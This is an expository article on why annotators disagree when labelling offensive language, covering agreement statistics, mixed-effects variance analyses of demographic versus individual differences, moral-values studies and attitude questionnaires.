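# Annotators' personal beliefs as a source of disagreement in labelling offensive language, and procedures that reduce it

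## How texts are labelled and why annotators disagree

Data annotation means labelling texts, images or recordings so that people can use them to train and test software. When annotators label offensive language, the items are mostly social media posts, and each label records whether the annotator finds the post offensive, hateful or toxic. Annotators often give the same item different labels. Some of these differences are mistakes, but others come from annotators' personal beliefs about what is true or right, for example about free speech or the group that a post attacks. Researchers have tried to measure these beliefs and have tried several procedures for keeping them out of the labels.

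### One post, five annotators

In an invented example, five annotators, each working alone, read a post from a thread about a town council: "This lot couldn't run a bath. Send them back where they came from." Asked "Is this post offensive?", three say yes and two say no. The organisers use the majority answer, so the dataset lists the post as offensive, often without recording that two annotators disagreed.

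Real projects differ in how they label texts and handle disagreements. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful, abusive or offensive language, more than half of which included material from Twitter. Thirty-four used a plain yes-or-no label. Fifty-four used a hierarchy of labels, and 43 of those began with a yes-or-no question followed by finer ones. When annotators disagreed, the creators of 48 datasets took a majority vote, those of 27 brought in additional annotators, and those of nine discarded the disputed items.

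Some projects ask for a rating instead. In a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, annotators answered the question "How toxic/hateful/disrespectful or offensive does this post seem to you?" on a five-point scale. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) reuses the data and turns the ratings into yes-or-no labels by averaging six per post and counting any average above 2.5 as toxic. A post rated 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 would be labelled toxic, although half the annotators saw nothing wrong with it. The words "to you" make this descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own view, rather than prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written standard.

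### What the labels are for

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, write that language model developers train models on such labels, derive reward signals from them, and evaluate models against them. An older use is content filtering. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a toxicity score for a comment. Jigsaw trained it on human labels. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that at its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and that the New York Times and other publishers built it into their comment systems. Language model developers then used Perspective to remove flagged text from their training data and to score the finished models, so some annotators' judgements of online comments influenced both the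 training and the evaluation of these models.

Jigsaw did not document who Perspective's annotators were. Perspective flags African-American English too often, and Hartmann and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused this. Outsiders have limited time left to find out, because Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

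Classifiers that screen prompts to a language model for harmful requests depend on the same kind of label. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled 1,275 difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset. Their labels matched the original ones for 72% of the prompts. A classifier that had learned the original labels perfectly would therefore be wrong on 28% of these prompts when scored against the new labels.

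### Where disagreement comes from

Carelessness, an ambiguous text, missing context and a gap in the guidelines can split annotators three to two even when their opinions don't differ. Suppose the five annotators of the council post explained how they decided. One pressed the wrong key. One took "where they came from" to mean foreign countries, and another took it to mean the councillors' previous jobs. The fourth did not know who the councillors were and guessed. The fifth thought the post rude but found nothing in the instructions about whether insults to elected officials count as offensive.

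In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) studied disagreements over how to label English tweets about covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowdworkers had marked each tweet as offensive or not. A trained linguist then read 2,574 of the tweets without a unanimous label and assigned each a likely cause of disagreement. Classifiers also do worse on tweets that divide annotators. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) cites earlier results in which classifiers had an F1 score of about 0.91 on tweets that all five annotators had labelled alike, and 0.62 on those with a three-to-two split. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.

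| Category | What it covers | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | Divisive topics, swear words and threats, to which people react differently | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguity | Sarcasm, metaphor, wordplay, rhetorical questions, reported speech | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | Slang, links, fragments of a longer thread | 360 | 14% |
| Sloppy annotation | Plain errors | 12 | 0.5% |

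Three examples illustrate the categories. An annotator labelled "In a singular voice, art across the world.." as offensive, which can only be an error. "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" opens a thread and means little without the rest. The meaning of "2nd wave about to be a bitch" is clear, but annotators disagree about whether the swear word is still insulting.

The two-thirds figure for subjectivity is less certain than it looks. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, and the counts include only the first. A second linguist, who checked 200 of the tweets, reached only moderate agreement with the first linguist. The share of errors is tiny partly because the dataset's creators had already screened out poor annotators. More seriously, the linguist knew nothing about the five people who labelled each tweet. Sandri and colleagues inferred "personal bias" from the topic, on the grounds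 that opinions probably differed about tweets on Trump or Black Lives Matter. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, makes the same criticism. The two-thirds figure therefore counts tweets on which annotators' beliefs could plausibly have mattered, without measuring those beliefs.

The scheme also has no category for disagreements caused by gaps in the guidelines. A dispute about "bitch" goes under subjectivity, although one line in the instructions about casual swearing might have settled it. Xu and Jurgens cover such gaps with a broader division into data factors (ambiguous or poor-quality text), task factors and annotator factors. Task factors include vague instructions, the choice of scale, the order of the items and fatigue. Finer scales, for instance, produce more disagreement than yes-or-no labels. The survey divides annotator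 factors into individual traits, group identities and inconsistency. It also distinguishes random from systematic variation. Random slips tend to cancel out as a project adds annotators, but systematic differences do not, so the majority label then depends on whom the project recruited.

Even when it is clear which labels annotators disagree over, it is hard to tell why. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that in HateXplain, a dataset with the labels hateful, offensive and normal, 42.6% of all disagreement is between hateful and offensive. Annotators disagreed on 67.9% of the offensive posts and 35.5% of the normal ones. The paper treats the choice between hateful and offensive as a matter of values, but the disagreement could just as well come from overlapping definitions of the two labels, and the counts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

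It matters which cause is behind a disagreement because the remedies differ. Oesterling and colleagues recommend training and quality control for annotators who misunderstood the task, clearer wording for ambiguous policies, and deliberation where people hold different values. They add that the last two causes overlap, as they do in the council post. A rule that insults to officials never count would fill the gap in the instructions by adopting one side's opinion.

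### Beliefs, preferences and demographic attributes

Annotators can also disagree when neither has made a mistake or missed any context. For example, Carla and Joan are both 34-year-old women living in Canada, and both read the council post as telling immigrant councillors to leave the country, but only Carla marks it offensive.

A demographic attribute is a group membership such as age, gender, race or country of residence. Carla and Joan share their age, gender and country, so these attributes cannot explain why their labels differ. A personal belief is something an annotator holds to be true, and a value is something they hold to be right. Carla believes that posts like this one drive immigrants out of public life. Joan may dislike the post as much as Carla does, but one of her values is that people should be free to abuse politicians in whatever terms they like.

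One disagreement is weak evidence of a lasting difference, though. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks, so Joan might well say yes to the same post next week. If, over hundreds of posts, she keeps labelling insults to politicians as inoffensive when most other annotators mark them as offensive, she has a labelling preference, a stable tendency to label certain kinds of text more strictly or more leniently than others do. The term applies whatever the cause. Joan's preference may come from her view of free speech, but somebody with no such view could show the same pattern after years of moderating far worse material. Her past labels are enough to reveal the preference, but finding out what she believes requires asking her.

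Demographic attributes are still relevant, because a belief can be more common in one group than in another, which shifts the group's average label. But Xu and Jurgens caution that group identity does not uniformly predict how an individual labels. Much of the variation in labels is between people with identical answers on a demographic form.

Most datasets include too little information about their annotators to show any of this. Of the 135 datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues, 78 report nothing about their annotators. The rest mostly give age (33 datasets), gender (33) and language (32). Only three give political leaning, the standard demographic question closest to a belief. Xu and Jurgens list 24 datasets that keep individual labels together with some description of the annotators, but age and gender are the most common details there too. A few datasets cover beliefs more directly.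 Sap and colleagues recorded racial attitudes and beliefs about free speech, and D3CODE, an offensive-language dataset from 21 countries, includes annotators' scores for six moral foundations, which are broad concerns such as care and loyalty.

Convenience probably explains much of this. Annotators can report their age with one click, but measuring a belief requires an attitude scale, which is a set of statements whose answers researchers combine into one score. Researchers also have to decide in advance which beliefs might matter. Oesterling and colleagues point out that asking annotators to explain each label adds a good deal of work, and that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. An analyst who has only ages and genders will therefore find only the differences these can explain, and will treat the difference between Carla and Joan as noise.

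### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually summarise inter-annotator agreement as one number per dataset. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. This measure is misleadingly high when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators read 100 posts and each marks five as offensive, but only one post is on both lists. They agree on that post and on the 91 that neither marked, so their percentage agreement is 92%, even though they agree on only one of the nine posts that at least one of them marked as offensive.

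Chance-corrected measures deal with this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach if each handed out labels at random, at their own usual rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, the probability that both annotators would label a post offensive by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the probability that both would label it inoffensive is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had labelled 50 posts offensive and they had still agreed on 92, expected agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84.

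This version is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains in a guide to these measures. Real hate speech data behave much like the invented example. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give figures for 13 such datasets, and in three of them all annotators agreed on about the same share of the posts:

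| Dataset | Share of the commonest label | Posts with full agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (posts from the network Gab) | about 90% | 75.4% | 0.28 |
| Twi | 84% | 75.5% | 0.48 |
| Hausa | 68% | 76.1% | 0.65 |

Across these datasets, kappa falls as one label comes to dominate, although the comparison is rough because the English data have two labels and the others three. Opinions differ on how far a low kappa in such cases reflects poor work by the annotators. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that a lopsided set of labels can lower kappa even when judges often agree, and reports raw agreement beside it. In the worked example, the low kappa reflects real disagreement, because the two annotators rarely picked out the same posts. Sandri and colleagues' two linguists reached a kappa of 0.591, and the annotators for *Paved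 with True Intents* reached 0.55 on yes-or-no labels. Both count as "moderate" by a common convention, but James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted.

A low kappa also leaves the cause open. Joan's considered view lowers it exactly as much as a wrong key does.

Krippendorff's alpha, the other common measure, is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works for any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5.

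## Separating individual differences from demographic differences

Carla and Joan disagree about the council post although they share an age, a gender and a country. Two people prove little about annotators in general, so researchers have used whole datasets to examine how much ratings vary between demographic groups and how much they vary within them. They usually start by comparing group averages, and it is easy to read too much into such a comparison.

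### From a group average to its members

Suppose that 100 people under 50 and 100 people aged 50 or over rate the council post from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive):

| Rating | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Average | 2.55 | 2.75 |

The older group's average is 0.2 points higher, and with enough annotators this difference would be statistically significant. Yet 95 of the 100 older people could each be paired with a different younger person who gave the same rating. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the older one would have rated the post more harshly 42.5% of the time and less harshly 34% of the time. Otherwise, their ratings would be the same.

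An ecological fallacy is an inference from a group's average to its individual members, such as concluding from these averages that a particular 60-year-old is strict. Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues applied the term to data labelling in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). Xu and Jurgens trace the warning against this fallacy to a 1950 paper by Robinson, and add that the effect of group identity depends on the task. For instance, demographic attributes do not consistently explain why people differ in judging whether two words have similar meanings.

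The difference of 0.2 points is still real, and it can change a post's label when a project averages the ratings. If a project counted every average above 2.6 as offensive, it would label the council post offensive if it had recruited the older group and inoffensive if it had recruited the younger one.

### Dividing the variance

To compare group differences with individual ones, researchers divide up the variance, which is the average squared distance of the ratings from their overall mean. In the table, the overall mean is 2.65 and the variance is about 1.33. Each age group's average is 0.1 from the overall mean, so the difference between the groups contributes 0.1², or 0.01, which is 0.75% of the variance. The other 99% comes from differences between people in the same age group.

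Separating Joan's general leniency from her reaction to one particular post requires many ratings from each annotator and several annotators for each item. *Who and What?* (2026) describes such data as cross-classified, because each rating belongs to one annotator and to one item. A mixed-effects model uses this structure to split every rating into parts:

rating = overall average + item + group + annotator + remainder

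Suppose Joan gives the council post a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The average over all posts and annotators is 1.0. This post receives ratings 1.5 points above that average, Canadians rate 0.1 points below it, and Joan rates 0.7 points below other Canadians. Adding these differences to the average gives 1.7, leaving a remainder of 0.3 from Joan's rating of 2. The −0.7 is Joan's random intercept, her personal baseline.

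If the parts are unrelated to one another, their variances add up too:

variance of ratings = item variance + group variance + annotator variance + remainder variance

Because each annotator rates many items, the analyst can separate differences between annotators from the remainder. Suppose the remainder has a variance of 0.8 and each annotator rates 40 items. After correcting for which items each annotator saw, their average ratings would still vary by chance even if they were all equally strict, with a variance of 0.8 / 40 = 0.02. If the averages actually have a variance of 0.72, then about 0.70 must come from differences between the annotators.

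A random intercept is a single number per person, so it captures only how strict someone is overall. Joan is lenient about insults to politicians. If she were also unusually strict about insults to disabled people, the two tendencies could cancel out and leave her intercept at zero. Both preferences would then end up in the remainder, together with her accidental errors. One remedy is to add interactions, which let the effect of an annotator's characteristics depend on the text. *Who and What?* does this with up to 19 annotator characteristics and more than 300 item features, because groups may differ only on certain texts.

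### Ratings from 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, fitted a mixed-effects model to ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each region had at least 500 participants, and all participants rated their own English as highly proficient. They rated 4,554 online comments from two of Jigsaw's toxicity datasets. Half the comments came from a pool on which the original annotators had tended to disagree, 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the remaining 10% expressed moral sentiments.

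Each participant rated 40 items on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people from every region rated each item. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, the effect of which is discussed with the other evidence on written rules. Everyone then filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 36 statements measure six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. One statement about care is "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard." Each participant received a score from 1 to 5 on each concern.

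The average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, against 0.80 in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Averages this low imply that the scale ran from 0 to 4. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender and socio-economic status. But the largest gap between two regions, 0.39 points, is less than a third of the standard deviation of the ratings within either region.

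The division of the variance makes the same point more precisely:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Individual annotators | 39.5% |
| Country | 2.9% |
| Region | 0.7% |
| Items and remainder | 56.9% |

Differences between individuals therefore account for eleven times as much variance as country and region together. Joni Salminen and colleagues reported the same ordering in their 2018 paper, *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, But More by Individual*.

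These percentages depend on who took part and which comments they read. People from different countries who join the same online panel and read English fluently probably resemble one another more than their compatriots do, which would shrink the shares for country and region. Half of the comments came from the disputed middle of the toxicity range. A sample that ran from harmless remarks to blatant threats would have raised the items' share and lowered the annotators' share. The 39.5% figure is therefore specific to this study and will probably differ in other datasets.

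### Care, purity and the country average

Davani and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, to test whether moral scores help explain regional differences in ratings. They found that both ratings and moral scores differ by region, and that part of the regional difference in ratings runs through two of the six moral concerns, Care (estimated effect −0.034) and Purity (−0.007). Each estimate is a single figure covering eight regions, so it is hard to translate into rating points, but neither is evidence that moral scores account for much of the regional gap. In most regions people with higher Care scores gave higher ratings, but in the Sinosphere they gave lower ones, apparently because of the unusual data from China.

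The word "effect" also implies a causal direction that the design cannot establish. Participants answered the moral questionnaire right after rating 40 comments, many of them unpleasant. Reading abuse could have made some of them agree more strongly that people deserve protection from harm, so the influence between ratings and Care scores may run in both directions.

The next analysis split each person's score in two. An annotator's Care score equals the average for their country plus their own deviation from that average:

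Care score = country average + personal deviation

An Egyptian who scores 4.5, in a country that averages 4.0, has a personal deviation of 0.5 (the figures are invented). Entering both parts into the mixed-effects model gives each its own slope, the change in the rating that goes with one extra point:

| | Slope for country average | Slope for personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.27 (p = 0.087) | 0.14 (p < 0.001) |
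| Purity | 0.05 (p = 0.530) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |

People who score one point above their compatriots on Care rate comments 0.14 points higher. The slopes for the country averages are not statistically significant, and Davani and colleagues conclude that ratings are associated mainly with individual values and less with national norms.

The slopes support that conclusion less well than the p-values seem to. For Purity the two slopes are identical, and for Care the country slope is almost twice as large as the personal one. The country slopes aren't statistically significant because there are only 21 countries, compared with more than 4,000 people. A p-value of 0.087 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.58 for the country slope on Care, so the true slope could be zero or four times the size of the personal slope. The study does establish that people's own Care scores are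 related to their ratings, even among people from the same country.

Other country-level results in the paper are equally fragile. Ratings were higher on average in countries that score high on individualism on a well-known index of national cultures, but inferring that individualistic people are easily offended would be the ecological fallacy again. Cultural similarity to the United States was significantly related to the ratings only when the researchers left out China (p = 0.005, compared with p = 0.18 when China was included).

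### How much can moral values explain?

Individual differences make up 39.5% of the variance, and moral scores are related to ratings at the individual level. These two findings do not by themselves show that moral values explain most of the 39.5%. The abstract of *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* comes close to claiming this when it describes the role of moral values as "far more important" than that of geography and culture.

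A slope of 0.14 is too small for that. The share of the differences between annotators that a score explains is

share = slope² × variance of the score / variance between annotators

Davani and colleagues do not calculate this share. The estimate below is therefore not theirs, and combines their published figures with two assumptions. The ratings within the regions listed above have standard deviations between 1.19 and 1.48, so 1.35 is a reasonable value for the whole dataset. That makes the total variance about 1.82 and the variance between annotators 0.395 × 1.82 = 0.72. The other assumption is the spread of the Care scores, taken here to have a standard deviation of 0.7 on their five-point scale. Then

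share = 0.14² × 0.7² / 0.72 = 0.0096 / 0.72 ≈ 1.3%

Less favourable assumptions (a standard deviation of 0.5 for Care and 1.48 for the ratings) lower the central estimate from 1.3% to 0.6%, and more favourable ones (1.0 and 1.19) raise it to 3.5%. Purity, with a slope of 0.05, adds almost nothing. The calculation assumes that the relation is linear and the same everywhere, but the pattern is reversed in the Sinosphere. Questionnaire scores also contain random error, which flattens slopes. If 30% of the variance in Care scores were random error, correcting for it would raise the central estimate to about 1.9%.

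The slope predicts a difference of 0.56 points between the average ratings of two annotators at opposite ends of the Care scale, one scoring 1 and the other 5. The standard deviation of annotators' baselines is larger, at about 0.85.

Care explains about 0.5% of the total variance on the central assumptions and 1.4% on the most generous ones, which is about as much as region and less than country. The data therefore support the claim that individuals differ far more than countries do, but not the claim that measured moral values matter far more than geography. Something other than Care and Purity accounts for nearly all of the 39.5%.

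Other beliefs are one candidate. A general concern for people's welfare is a long way from a view on whether offensive speech should be restricted, and a questionnaire about the latter might do better. But several things that are not beliefs also raise or lower a person's average:

- Some people avoid the ends of any scale, and others use them freely. Carla's 4 and a stranger's 3 may express the same opinion.
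- Each participant seems to have done all the ratings in one sitting, typically 13 minutes long. A bad mood that day would shift the whole set and look exactly like a lasting trait.
- Somebody who clicks "not offensive at all" to finish quickly gets a low baseline without holding any view.

Carelessness is probably the smallest of the three, because the researchers hid five plainly inoffensive comments among the items as a check and dropped anyone who failed it. They also removed people who answered too fast, too slowly or uniformly. No similar check removed the effects of mood or habits of scale use. To separate mood from lasting strictness, the same people would have to rate comments again some weeks later.

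For these reasons, 39.5% is an upper limit on how far beliefs explain people's general strictness in this dataset. Beliefs can also have effects that this limit doesn't cover. If a belief makes Joan lenient about politicians and strict about other targets, it barely changes her baseline, and its effect is somewhere in the 56.9% that the model assigns to items and the remainder.

### Grouping people by values instead of region

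If shared values matter more than shared geography, annotators with similar moral scores should agree with one another more than annotators from the same region do. To test this on the same data, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, used a clustering algorithm to sort the participants into six groups with similar scores on the moral questionnaire. None of the groups matched a region, and every region had members in several groups. Still, people who agreed strongly with statements of every kind came mostly from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries, and those who agreed least came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere.

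The researchers then measured chance-corrected agreement inside each group and between its members and everyone else. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ratio that exceeds 1 when members agree with one another more than with outsiders. These are six of the fourteen groups, including the extremes of each kind:

| Group | Agreement inside | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
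| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Moral cluster: low on Purity, moderate on the rest | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.46 |
| Moral cluster: high on everything | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.05 |
| Moral cluster: low on nearly everything | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

One moral cluster has the highest ratio of any group, but the other five have ratios of 1.05 or less, and members of one of those five agree with outsiders more than with one another. Six of the eight regions have ratios significantly above 1, though only three remain significant after correction for the number of tests. Region generally predicts who will agree with whom better than moral cluster does, which is consistent with the small slope for Care.

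However, knowing an annotator's region or moral profile does little to predict their labels. Even in the group that agrees most, agreement is only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement is low partly because the researchers chose many of the comments for being divisive.

### Where group differences matter

Regional differences can change the labels in a dataset even when they explain only a small share of the variance. Davani and colleagues list comments on which the majority verdict depends on the region. One complains about transgender athletes and blames feminism. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not. Oceania has one of the lowest average ratings of any region, below that of sub-Saharan Africa, but the order was reversed on this comment. A single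 baseline for each region cannot capture this reversal. In general, comments that mention a social group produced the most disagreement.

Groups differed in how often they answered "I do not understand this message" instead of giving a rating. Women chose this option for 5% of items and men for 3%. Annotators from Oceania, North America and Western Europe chose it for 6%, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. The regional difference is surprising because the comments were in English. Perhaps native speakers were more willing to admit confusion. The researchers dropped these answers from the rest of the analysis, which removed more judgements from some groups than from others.

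Classifiers' scores reflect average differences between groups. Davani and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity scores with the majority ratings from each region and found the highest correlations for Latin America and the Arab countries and the lowest for Oceania and the Sinosphere. Agreement was also slightly higher with annotators who scored high on Care.

Within a single country, the best-known evidence comes from POPQUORN, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected from samples that match the US population in sex, age and race. For the part on offensiveness, 262 annotators rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Each of them rated about 50 comments, each comment received 8.7 ratings on average, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29. A mixed-effects model then estimated how far each group's ratings lay from those of a reference group:

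| Group | Difference in rating | Reference group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.02 (not significant) | Men |
| Non-binary people | −0.24 | Men |
| Black annotators | +0.18 | Asian annotators |
| White annotators | −0.10 | Asian annotators |
| Hispanic annotators | −0.41 | Asian annotators |
| Aged 60 to 64 | +0.31 | Aged 18 to 25 |
| Over 65 | +0.12 | Aged 18 to 25 |
| Graduate degree | +0.05 (not significant) | High school |

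Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white annotators did. Pei and Jurgens warn that a classifier trained on white annotators' labels may underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black readers.

Pei and Jurgens also compared the new ratings with the comments' original offensiveness scores. The correlation was 0.66 for white annotators and about 0.4 each for Black and Asian annotators, so they infer that the original annotators were probably mostly white. Group size could also explain the gap. In a sample that mirrors the US population, a comment with eight or nine ratings gets about one from a Black annotator and several from white annotators. An average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it would correlate better with the original scores even if both groups held the same opinions.

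The model has a more serious weakness. It includes a random intercept for each comment but none for each annotator, so it treats 50 ratings by one Black annotator as if 50 different Black annotators had each supplied one. If that person happens to be strict, the model counts the strictness 50 times as evidence about Black Americans. The standard formula for this problem says that standard errors should be larger by a factor of

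√(1 + (ratings per annotator − 1) × share of variance between annotators)

Pei and Jurgens do not report the share of variance between annotators. If it were 30%, the correction factor would be √(1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 4. The difference between Black and Asian annotators is 0.184 with a standard error of 0.045, so it is four standard errors from zero. After the correction it would be only about one standard error from zero, which could easily happen by chance. The difference may still exist, but 262 people divided by race, gender and nine or ten age bands are too few to establish it. A re-analysis of POPQUORN that bears on this question is covered with the evidence on opinions about particular posts.

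The correction has changed conclusions elsewhere. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) compares an ordinary regression on labelled tweets with a mixed-effects model that has random intercepts for both annotators and tweets. In the mixed-effects model, gender no longer has a significant effect. The regional differences in the 21-country study are better supported, because Davani and colleagues included an annotator level in their model.

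### Attributing divided opinions to groups

Averages can also hide group differences. If women find one comment more offensive than men do, and men find another more offensive than women do, the two groups may have the same average over both comments. Agreement measures don't help much either, because a low alpha can come from mild disagreement among all annotators or from strong disagreement between two groups.

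Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, look for the camps directly. They call a comment polarised when its ratings form more than one peak. Suppose 20 annotators rate a comment, and 10 choose 1, two choose 2, one chooses 3, one chooses 4 and six choose 5. The highest peak is at 1. If there is only one camp, the counts should not rise again after that peak, but here they rise from one at rating 4 to six at rating 5. The polarisation score is the largest such rise divided by the height of the highest peak, which is 5 / 10 = 0.5 in this example. A score of 0 means there is a single peak.

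If gender explains the split, the women's ratings should form one peak and the men's another. In a simulated example in the paper, the score is 0.62 for all annotators, 0.10 for the women and 0.37 for the men.

They first asked whether some polarisation cannot be attributed to any group. For each comment, they searched possible groupings of its annotators, with at least three people per group, for the one with the lowest polarisation. If that score is above zero, no division of the annotators by age, race, belief or anything else can fully explain the split, and they call the remainder "inherent" polarisation. Many comments had some in two datasets with five or six annotators per comment: the 2022 data of Sap and colleagues, and a set of more than 100,000 comments that Deepak Kumar and colleagues published in 2021. There was none in DICES-350 and DICES-990, two sets of chatbot conversations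 with about 123 and 73 annotators per conversation, respectively.

This contrast probably reflects the number of annotators more than their opinions. Take five people who rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Every group of three or more has a gap in its ratings and therefore a score above zero, even though dividing them into low, middle and high raters would describe them well. With eleven people on a five-point scale, at least three must have given the same rating, and those three form a "group" with a score of zero whether or not they have anything else in common. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that no explanation was found in the smaller datasets because the relevant group had too few members among the annotators. They find that estimates of polarisation become more stable up to about 20 annotators per item, far more than most offensive-language datasets have, and improve little after that.

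For real groups they used a stricter test. They compared the average polarisation inside a group, say Black annotators, with the average inside random groups of the same size, and rescaled the difference so that 0 means the group is no different from a random one. The significant results for race and gender include the following:

| Dataset | Annotators per item | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
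| Kumar and colleagues | about 5 | Black 0.21 | none |
| Sap and colleagues | 5 or 6 | none | men 0.09, women −0.24 |
| DICES-350 | 123 | Black −0.04, Asian 0.07 | none |
| DICES-990 | about 73 | Black 0.09, Latino −0.13, white −0.12 | men 0.03, women −0.02 |

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos report a significant effect of race on polarisation in three of the four datasets and of gender in two, which is weaker support than their conclusion that both consistently explain it. It is also unclear what the signs of these effects mean, because the paper's text and formula conflict. They write that a positive value marks a group that disagrees with the other annotators, and a negative value marks one that is divided internally. But their formula subtracts the random groups' polarisation from the group's own, so a positive value means the group is more divided than chance would predict. Under either interpretation,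 the effect for Black annotators in DICES-350 is the opposite of the effect in the Kumar data and DICES-990.

Despite these problems, there is evidence that some groups' ratings are distributed differently from those of random groups of the same size. Because the method works comment by comment before averaging, it can detect differences that cancel out in a comparison of means, but it cannot identify which comments are responsible. Most of the values are small, and the largest, 0.53 for transgender annotators in the Kumar data, is based on only 31 labels.

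The Kumar data also include answers to a few opinion questions, and some of these were as informative as race. Annotators who said that toxic comments are never a problem had a value of 0.30, higher than that of any racial group in the table, though this value is also based on few labels (92). Those who said that religion is not important to them had a value of −0.11, based on more than a thousand labels.

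## Measuring beliefs with attitude questionnaires

Care and Purity scores explain very little of the difference between strict and lenient annotators, but opinions about free speech, racism or feminism might explain more. Social psychologists have been writing scales to measure such opinions for decades, and several research groups have given these scales to annotators and compared the scores with the annotators' labels.

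### From statements to a score

An attitude scale contains several statements because any single answer is unreliable. People misread a statement or agree with it for some unrelated reason, and these errors partly cancel out over several statements. Some statements usually contradict the belief, so that a person who agrees with everything does not get a high score. Researchers reverse the answers to these statements before averaging, so on a scale from 1 to 5, a 1 counts as a 5 and a 2 as a 4.

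Suppose Joan answers five statements about offensive speech, shortened here, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much so"):

| Statement | Joan's answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Saying something offensive online should have consequences | 2 | 4 (reversed) |
| Platforms should remove offensive posts | 1 | 5 (reversed) |
| Hate speech does not exist, only speech | 3 | 3 |
| People should be free to say things that offend others | 5 | 5 |
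| Free speech matters more than people's feelings | 4 | 4 |

Her score is the average, 4.2. The statements and the "to you" question quoted earlier both come from *Annotators with Attitudes* by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021; conference version 2022). Their published list marks only the first statement as reversed. That is probably a misprint, but if they did score the second statement the wrong way round, the scale is less accurate as a result.

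Researchers then check the scale's reliability, meaning how little random error its scores contain. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha. For k statements with equal variances and an average correlation of r between them,

Cronbach's alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five statements with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. Longer scales have a higher alpha even if the average correlation between their statements is the same. For example, a four-statement scale of social dominance orientation, the view that some groups in society should stand above others, had an alpha of 0.82 in *The Relationship between the Brexit Vote and Individual Predictors of Prejudice*, and a 16-statement scale had 0.94 in *Quiet ego is associated with positive attitudes toward Muslims*. By the formula, the average correlation between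 statements was about 0.5 in both, so the longer scale's alpha was higher because of its length. A single statement would have a reliability of only about 0.5.

Random error weakens the relation between scores and ratings:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability)

A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.55 with the five-statement scale and as 0.42 with a single statement.

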